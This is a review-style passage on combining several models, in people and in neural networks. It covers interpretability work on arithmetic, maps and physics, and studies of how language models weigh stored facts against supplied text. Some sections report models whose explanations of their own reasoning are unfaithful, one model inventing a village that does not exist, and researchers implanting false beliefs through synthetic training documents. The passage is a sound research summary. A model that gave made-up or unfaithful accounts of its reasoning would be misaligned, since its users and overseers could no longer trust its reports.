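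Daw and colleagues used this distinction to explain how rats behave when a food loses its appeal. A rat that has recently learned to press a lever for food presses less after the experimenters make the food unattractive. A rat with much more training often keeps pressing. The model-based system can predict that the lever now leads to unwanted food, while the model-free system's stored value for pressing stays high. They proposed that the system with the less uncertain prediction takes control. The model-free system needs a lot of experience to become reliable, so it takes over only after long training.

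Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty tested a related idea in people in 2014. Participants made sequences of choices for rewards while the experimenters changed the goals and how predictable the results of each choice were. In the model that best explained their choices, both systems contributed, each weighted by how reliable its recent predictions had been. In brain scans, activity in two frontal regions followed these measures of reliability. The weighting resembles the way Hedge favours forecasters with good records, but it uses each system's record on its own predictions and doesn't guarantee low regret.

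The evidence for two systems can be interpreted another way. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare studied a different, widely used task in which people had seemed to mix the two kinds of learning. When they explained the task more thoroughly, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed that someone who uses a single, mistaken model of the task can appear to use both systems. Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in the same year that the division into two systems is too simple. O'Doherty and colleagues have since extended the theory to a "mixture of experts" that includes learning by watching other people.

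### Averaging one's own estimates

People can also use conflicting views deliberately. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether a person's second guess adds anything to the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) describes how they asked people eight general knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. One group gave the second guesses immediately and another gave them three weeks later.

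Averaging the two guesses reduced the error of the first by about 6 per cent in the immediate group and 16 per cent in the delayed group. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed one about a third as much. In the preregistered 2014 study, averaging also reduced error in both groups.

The gain is small because a person's two guesses share much of their error. By the formula for correlated errors used earlier for language models, two equally accurate guesses whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth only 1.1 independent guesses. Waiting probably helps because people forget their first answer and some of the reasoning behind it.

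In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They asked people for the dates of historical events, then told them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give another estimate. This is closer to consulting a second model than simply guessing again. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by about 4 per cent, compared with almost nothing when people guessed again without these instructions. Averaging the first estimate with another person's reduced it by about 7 per cent.

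A second guess can help even if it is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone's first guess is 1780. Averaging the two guesses improves on the first if the second is between 1780 and 1860. A guess of 1850 is much worse than the first, but the average is 1815, which is slightly better. A guess of 1770 would make the average worse than the first guess, because 1770 is even further off in the same direction.

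*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about how dependable the gain from averaging one person's estimates is. In *On an effective and efficient method* (2023), people made a second estimate from someone else's perspective. Averaging their two estimates reduced the error for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but this was no more accurate than using estimates from two people. The method is therefore most useful when nobody else is available to ask.

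### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence about people who use many models comes from political forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. He used a questionnaire to divide them by thinking style into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are less confident in any of them. The names come from an essay by Isaiah Berlin.

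Foxes made more accurate forecasts than hedgehogs. Their probabilities were closer to how often events happened, and they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. But simple statistical rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, did better than even most of the foxes.

Tetlock couldn't assign experts at random to be foxes or hedgehogs, so other differences between the two groups may explain the result. Hedgehogs tended to hold more extreme views and give more extreme probabilities, which sharply worsen accuracy scores when they are wrong. A cautious expert with one model might also have done well. The questionnaire measured general habits of thought, not which models experts used for each forecast or how they combined them.

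When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how events could unfold, foxes raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the totals often went well above 100 per cent. Hedgehogs did this less because they rejected more of the scenarios. Someone who draws on several models may therefore need to check separately that the resulting probabilities are consistent with each other.

In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training, which included advice to combine different estimates and to consider how often similar events had happened. In a 2016 paper, Welton Chang, Tetlock and others reported that trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained ones. The training contained several kinds of advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from using more than one model.

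## Tests of whether neural networks hold one world model or many partial ones

Psychologists have to infer mental models from people's answers and response times. Researchers studying a neural network can also record every number it calculates, change some of them and see how the output changes. They still disagree about whether a network that predicts well has learned a single model of its subject, often called a world model, or many partial ones.

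### Good predictions without a world model

Accurate predictions don't show whether a network holds one world model or many partial ones. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random stores no information about the board, but its move is legal unless that column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the program picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

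If a network has a single model of the game, it should make the same predictions after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. It should also quickly learn new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more discs in the left half. Tests like these can show that a network's answers don't fit one model, but not what produced the answers.

Researchers often use a probe, a simple formula fitted to read some fact, such as the number of discs in a column, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

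### Two partial calculations of 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They first built a "replacement model" that approximates the network's calculations using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern. They then traced how the features affected one another and found two main paths:

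- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If the network chose the nearest number ending in 5, any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95, while an estimate of 89 would lead to 85.

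Each path is a partial model of the sum. One gives only its approximate size (near 92) and the other only its last digit (5), so both are consistent with 95. They would conflict if, for example, one path favoured sums ending in 5 and the other favoured sums ending in 4. The example shows how a network can combine partial calculations, but not how it would handle a contradiction.

The network also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside plain sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, so the network had to add 36 and 59 to predict the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the network predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output and that plain sums and predicting the year share part of their calculation.

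When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers also traced its calculation in that conversation and found the same features as before. A model's explanation of its method is therefore not reliable evidence of what it calculates.

The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published successful cases. The replacement model also misses part of what the original network does. The addition example shows that a network can work this way, but not how common this is.

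### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four other language models, including Llama 3 8B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some possible answers. For example, one neuron responds to 226 − 68 because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

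Suppose two more rules favour numbers that end in 8 and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both the range and the last digit, and of these only 158 has the right remainder. The network adds the scores and converts the totals to probabilities with an exponential function, so adding scores has the effect of multiplying probabilities. If each rule makes the answers it favours ten times as likely relative to the rest, 158 is ten times as likely as 168 or 178. Combining the rules this way resembles the pooling rule that Dietrich and List recommend for forecasts based on separate evidence.

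Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered by replacing parts of the network's activity with activity from a different sum. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and late layer were enough to account for most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

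Slightly more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. The researchers had expected that the model might fail when too few rules applied to a sum. In saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually during training. The rules were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, so there was no sign that they had replaced a more general method.

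The researchers themselves defined the types of rule, and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped enough with the pattern they expected. The models also process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to add column by column. A model that processes one digit at a time might use a different method.

Like the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, this one includes rules for approximate size and for particular digits. But the features in Haiku form paths of several steps, whereas Nikankin and colleagues emphasise separate rules whose effects add up. Both accounts could be right, because they describe different networks.

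### A street map recovered from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tested networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of directions, such as "north, east, north", and the networks learned to predict the next one. One network was trained on the shortest routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, and another on random walks through the streets.

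Both networks seemed to have learned the map. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

The researchers then took two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with one map should accept the same continuations after both routes. It should also accept different continuations from different places, whenever the streets require this. Finally, the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. These are some of the results:

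| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Accepts the same continuations after two routes to one place | 10% | 50% |
| Finds the continuations that distinguish two places | 20% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
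| Completes a valid route with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |

The first network could find the shortest route but usually couldn't recover after being forced off it. We would expect this from a model with a narrow scope, because the shortest routes it was trained on contained no detours.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the second network's routes. Their method used real streets where it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets in physically impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. This makes it unlikely that the network had an accurate map and only made occasional random errors.

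The test of matching continuations is strict, however. A pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one continuation after the first route but not the second. In the main version, the network "accepts" a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1 per cent. Nearly equal probabilities, such as 1.1 per cent after the first route and 0.9 per cent after the second, can therefore make a pair fail.

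The network with the impossible map also coped better with detours. It completed 74 per cent of its routes even when each turn had a 75 per cent chance of being replaced. So a network can have an incoherent map and still navigate well, at least when the aim is to reach the destination by any legal route. The results show that the network's routes don't fit a single map, but not whether they fit several partial maps, such as one for each neighbourhood.

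### One law of gravity, several or none

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

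They then trained it further on a small set of correct forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already used Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers also used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none was Newton's law. One of them,

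F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple prediction method had the true masses, positions and velocities to work from, the same program recovered Newton's law from all five samples of its predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But each of the five samples was a random selection of 1,000 points from the same network's predictions. If those predictions follow no simple formula, the program will fit chance patterns and is likely to produce a different formula each time. The results are therefore good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but weak evidence that it contains several laws of its own.

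The same study gives clearer evidence of a partial model in the board game Othello. The researchers trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to predict the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not enough to describe it fully. This partial model still helped them judge which player had more pieces. A network first trained on legal moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without that training.

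The researchers also gave a small version of the gravity test to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the missing numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law when asked. Like Jack, who knew his neighbour's flat but couldn't name the person who lived there, they may have had information that they didn't use in the task. The trial covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

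*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the original failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a probe could recover the positions only roughly, and without accurate positions the network couldn't calculate accurate distances or forces.

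Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to correct its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions it could use. The table gives R² for their probes, which is 1 if a probe recovers a quantity exactly and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
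|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. With two positions, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton would have done. The reason is easier to see from an approximation that holds for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

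A network that predicts accurately from two positions must in effect work out the planet's acceleration, which is the force on the planet divided by its mass. Limiting the network to two positions therefore builds part of Newton's model into the task.

These two models don't conflict for a single planet and its sun, because Newton's law implies that the orbit is an ellipse. But they differ in scope. If another star passed nearby, the old ellipse would no longer fit, while a calculation based on forces could include the star's pull. For ordinary orbits, the network with 100 positions predicted better, because fitting a long path reduces the effect of errors in single positions. Someone choosing by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have picked the model with the narrower scope.

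Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes require researchers to know in advance what to look for. The probes also don't show that the network would use its representation of force in a new task, which was the original test.

### Do a language model's answers agree?

Language models can give contradictory answers to related questions, and early researchers tried to repair the answers without changing the network. In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced BeliefBank, which stored a model's answers and rules connecting them. A program called a constraint solver gave each answer and rule a weight, then looked for the set of answers that violated the smallest total weight of stored answers and rules, in effect choosing between maximal consistent subsets.

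Suppose a model answers that a swallow is a bird (with a weight of 0.9) and that it has gills (0.6), and a rule that birds do not have gills has a weight of 1. The penalty is 0.6 for changing the second answer, 0.9 for changing the first, and 1 for breaking the rule, so the solver correctly changes the second answer. BeliefBank also included relevant stored answers in later questions, which helped the model give answers consistent with them.

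ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, didn't need a list of rules. One model proposed several answers to each question, and a second estimated which answers supported or contradicted one another. A solver then chose the best combination. In the papers' own tests, both methods made answers more accurate as well as more consistent.

Consistent answers can still be false. Suppose the model also answers that a swallow is a fish (0.6), and a second rule with a weight of 1 excludes birds that are fish. Changing both mistakes now carries a penalty of 1.2, while changing the correct answer, that a swallow is a bird, carries a penalty of only 0.9. The solver therefore changes the correct answer and keeps the answer that a swallow is a fish. Two related mistakes can outweigh one correct answer, just as several similar models can outweigh a correct one when their predictions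 are averaged.

A model can also solve a problem and still be inconsistent in the steps towards the solution. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same seating as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3", so the same further statements should be possible after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent descriptions alike in only 21 per cent of cases. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best score, 53 per cent, although according to the paper's text no model exceeded 40 per cent. These models are now old, and the scoring was as strict as in the taxi test.

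The problem also appears in chemistry. Vafa, Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho, which found that language models make inconsistent predictions about a molecule when the form of its description changes. Repeating the same question is a weaker test, because a model can give the same answer each time and still contradict itself when the wording changes.

Inconsistent answers don't prove that a network contains several world models. It might have one model of the seats and misread one of the descriptions, or it might have no model of them. Consistent answers are ambiguous too, since a solver can derive them from a network's conflicting beliefs.

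### Representations that many tasks share

Other evidence suggests that language models are more than collections of separate rules. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the part of the calculation that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave synonyms in each language. This replacement is stronger evidence than a probe would give because it changed the output, but the researchers had to set the new features to several times their normal activity.

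Shared steps can also exist alongside shortcuts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which makes a more general claim about shared representations. The paper draws on a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information enters a "global workspace" that many of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar workspace in language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

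Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the network's activity affects the words it is likely to produce now or later. If h is the activity at one layer and position, and f is the activity in the final layer at the same or a later position, the method calculates

J = the average of ∂f/∂h

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying new activity by J gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer, which the researchers convert into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out information that the model could generally put into words, rather than information that affects a word in only one context.

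When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect, it output only the numbers. Using the lens, they also found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. The researchers report that the model uses such representations in several kinds of reasoning, and that the network's weights connect to them more broadly than to other representations. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning.

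This is evidence against the view that every partial calculation stays separate. In terms of Elga and Rayo's access tables, information in the workspace is available for many tasks, while much of the rest is available for only a few. But a shared workspace is not the same as a single world model, because information can be available to many tasks without being consistent. To test for consistency, researchers would need to find cases where two parts of the network supply conflicting information and see what reaches the workspace.

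The lens can also miss information, because it finds only concepts that correspond to single words or parts of words, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the workspace only approximately, and they don't claim that language models have the full structure the theory attributes to the brain.

Outside checks have begun. *J-Space*, an explanation of the method published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, write that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors and that the paper changed partly in response. This exchange doesn't replace independent experiments on other models.

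## How language models settle conflicts between stored facts and supplied text

Researchers can create a conflict in a language model by giving it text that contradicts something it learned in training. For example, a model that has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland might receive the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The experimenter then records whether the model gives the answer stored in the network or the one in the prompt.

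A language model should sometimes follow the supplied text over its stored facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina's men are football world champions. Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, so the model needs to accept a correction, but a model that accepts every correction is easy to mislead.

### A test with two candidate answers

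*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies these conflicts in computer code, describes the general form of the test. The experimenter first asks the model a question without any added text and treats the reply as its stored answer. They then ask the same question after a text that contradicts that answer, and classify the new reply as the stored answer, the text's answer or something else.

The first step matters because the text can't conflict with a fact the model never stored. Fouilhé and colleagues found that several small models could not name the author of any book in their test, so when those models accept a false author, the text isn't overriding a stored fact.

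Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models usually follow their stored answers or the supplied text. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave their stored answers about 47 per cent of the time. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models gave that answer about 96 per cent of the time. When Xie's team supplied passages on both sides, models tended to follow the one that matched their stored answer.

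Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports these figures and attributes the gap to coherence. A passage that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome by changing one word may still mention the Seine, which is evidence against the new answer, while one written from scratch can leave out such clues.

### How often current models follow the text

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, each with a sentence asserting a wrong answer. When the sentence simply came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, these rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent.

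In these longer conversations, the models followed the supplied text less often when the question was about something famous. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 85 per cent of the most obscure third of the questions and 54 per cent of the most famous third. Across the five models, the odds of following the text fell by 31 to 40 per cent with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the subject's monthly Wikipedia views. Fame made little difference to four of the five models when they had not already answered.

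Page views are an imperfect measure of which facts a model has stored, since a model can have information about a famous person but lack the fact in question. Some of the effect may therefore come from questions that the model could not have answered from its stored facts.

Instructions made a larger difference. The models answered from the document nearly every time when told to use only that. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Such instructions are meant to keep the two sources separate, as a bridge rule would, but they excluded stored facts much more reliably than they excluded the supplied text.

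Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models from four families and found that they gave their stored answers much more often. On average, they did so for 30 per cent of questions about capitals, 58 per cent about official languages and 7 per cent about company headquarters. Larger models did so more often. A coherent passage supporting the false answer made all 31 models more likely to give it, by a median of 19 percentage points.

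Some other influences are unrelated to evidence. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the statement from 29 to 93 per cent. Similar filler made some newer models follow the statement less often. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (and likewise for other countries) changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest such change as 80.

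Repetition can also decide which claim a model accepts. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models two conflicting texts about invented facts, so stored knowledge couldn't help. Models preferred the more credible source, but repeating the other source's claim could reverse their preference, and prompt instructions did not fully prevent this. Treating a repeated claim as added evidence is the same mistake a forecaster makes by counting copies of one model as separate models.

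### How the two answers compete inside the network

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next word or piece of a word.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the scores in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One of their 10,000 prompts was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could continue with "Apple" or "Google". Their account has four steps:

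1. In the early layers, the network retrieves "Apple" from its stored knowledge of the iPhone, while information about "Google" stays at the position of that word.
2. In later layers, attention heads carry information about both answers to the end of the prompt, where the network predicts the next word.
3. Some heads raise the score of "Google" by copying it. Others work against the copying.
4. The answer with the higher total score becomes more probable.

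Because the network converts scores to probabilities exponentially, an answer whose score is d higher than its rival's is e^d times as probable. Suppose recall adds 3 to the score of "Apple" and copying adds 5 to the score of "Google". "Google" then scores 2 higher and is about 7.4 times as probable as "Apple".

The copied answer scored higher than the stored one in 96 per cent of the prompts. Two of the network's 144 heads accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect against the copied answer. Both took information from the word "Google" and used it to lower that word's score, rather than to raise the score of "Apple". If they took 3 points off "Google" in the example, "Apple", the stored answer, would lead by 1 even though its own score had not changed.

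Ortu and colleagues checked that these heads affected the output by multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five. This raised the share of stored answers from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, divided the important heads into "memory heads", which retrieve the stored answer, and "context heads", which retrieve the answer in the prompt. They tested this division by switching heads off in eight models. Switching off context heads raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and switching off memory heads raised the average share of answers that matched the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. Instructing GPT-2 XL to use its memory lowered its share of stored answers from 59 to 12.5 per cent.

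Jin and colleagues also showed GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and another with a false one. It gave the true capital 97.6 per cent of the time, but mostly by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Stored knowledge can therefore compete with the supplied text and also affect which part of it a model copies.

### Heads that change roles

Later work confirmed that the two answers compete but found that the same head can promote either one. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested Gemma-2b with a single false sentence and with a longer coherent passage. Switching off one head raised the probability of the text's answer by 13 points with the single sentence but lowered it by 17 points with the passage. Two of the four heads with the largest effects on single sentences reversed in this way.

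The effects of changing several heads weren't additive. With a coherent passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. The network adds its components' outputs together, but a later head's output depends on what it receives from earlier ones, so we can't treat each head as a model with a fixed weight.

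Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work of Ortu and colleagues. They found that GPT-2 had not stored the true answer to almost half of the original prompts, but the main results held when they removed those prompts. The results were much weaker in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of answers that matched the stored fact only from 15 to 22 per cent. The method for finding important heads may work less well in that model, or the competition may involve more heads.

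They also showed how much the first results depended on the prompts. Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the false sentence raised GPT-2's share of stored answers from about 5 to 50 per cent, about as much as changing the two heads had. Many of the original prompts also contained the true answer in the product's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Changing the heads worked best on such subjects, and on most others the model still usually gave the false answer.

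*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that particular attention heads influence whether a model answers from stored facts or the supplied text across different sentence structures, but that strengthening them may not be a general way to increase factual answers. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a comparable competition in models that interpret images, between a small set of heads in the upper layers, which favoured what the picture showed, and the MLP blocks, which favoured stored knowledge.

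### Facts implanted by further training

A developer can also change the stored fact by training the model further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model then treats the new fact like its other knowledge. In one example, they taught Llama 3.3 70B that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

The most successful of the three methods tested was to train Llama on documents that treated the false claim as true. A language model wrote 40,000 of these, in varied forms such as news articles and textbook pages, and they were mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages for training. The other two methods were a persuasive prompt and a direct edit to the parts of the network associated with the fact.

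To see whether the new fact had replaced the old one, they used three kinds of test:

- *Use in other tasks.* They asked for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the baking temperature. Models trained on the documents usually relied on the new fact, as did models with the persuasive prompt. Directly edited models mostly didn't.
- *Pressure.* They told the model that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim. Most facts learned from documents survived this, but facts that came only from a prompt often did not.
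- *Internal activity.* They used probes fitted to separate true statements from false ones. For most facts learned from documents, the probes classified the new claim as true and the old one as false.

The probe result alone is weak evidence of replacement, because facts supplied in a prompt passed the same test and the models still abandoned many of them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test on a smaller model. They fitted probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five plausible but false claims about earlier events.

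The later events provide little evidence about replacement because the model had no earlier answer to replace. The undetected claims about earlier events are better evidence, but there are only three. The model may rely even on claims that the probe detected, because the probe could have responded to a quirk of the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

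When the new claim was very implausible, models clearly retained the old fact. One model was taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Like Stalnaker's chess player, whose good moves and bad advice came from different beliefs, this model used different information for different tasks.

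Even in the cake example, training made the new temperature the preferred answer without erasing the old one. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the false temperature sometimes mentioned that 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F anyway. Researchers could examine this more directly by tracing both answers through the network, as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does for contradictory biographies that a model learned in training.

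### Do the scores track reliability?

Summing the scores gives a graded result, as logarithmic pooling does by adding weighted log probabilities. But people who pool forecasts choose the weights deliberately, usually according to how reliable each source is.

Suppose a model's stored answers about capitals are right 90 per cent of the time, a type of document is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the stored answer is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that only the document is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If they disagree and one of them is right, the stored answer therefore has a 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 per cent, chance of being right. For an obscure subject on which the stored answers are right only 30 per cent of the time, the document has about an 84 per cent chance.

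Some of the results are consistent with this calculation. Models resist supplied text more on famous subjects, which they probably know better, and prefer credible sources to doubtful ones. Other results are not, since a paragraph about plant cells should not change any measure of reliability. When Dotsinski and colleagues began GPT-2's prompts with "Fact Check" instead of "Redefine", the model repeated the false claim slightly more often.

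*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time than about stable ones, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. This behaviour is also hard to defend, because a stored answer about who is prime minister is more likely to be out of date than one about who wrote a novel, so new text should count for more. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but those questions were mostly about stable facts such as the directors of films.

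When people combined sight and touch, the weight they gave each sense closely followed its measured precision. A similar test for language models would measure how often a model's stored answers and a given kind of document are right, calculate the best weights, and compare them with the model's choices. A subject's fame is only a rough substitute for measuring the accuracy of the stored answers, and most experiments on stored facts don't vary how often the documents are right.

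### Can a model report the conflict?

A deliberate reasoner can usually explain why it gave one source more weight than another. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) looked for such explanations in the written reasoning of eight models. One question was about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the supplied text described as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted that description when the prompt attributed it to a source, and rejected it when told to rely on its own knowledge. Both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who discovered a famous comet and taught the guitar.

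In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers under these two instructions. The two explanations had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.14 for unrelated explanations. Most of the written reasoning would therefore not help a reader work out why the answer changed. The reasoning can still be true, because a model's stored facts about Seki are the same under either instruction, but a useful explanation would also give the reason the model used the text or the stored fact.

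On obscure subjects, models rated their confidence slightly higher when they had known the fact beforehand, but this explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in confidence. Less confident models were more likely to follow the text. Models invented some of their explanations. When asked about The Hague and given a text that placed it in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska, although there is none.

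Longer reasoning does not reliably change the outcome. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason about its implanted facts and look for contradictions for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), beyond which it mostly repeated itself. The reasoning had almost no effect on its answers, and the model rarely changed its view once it had reached one.

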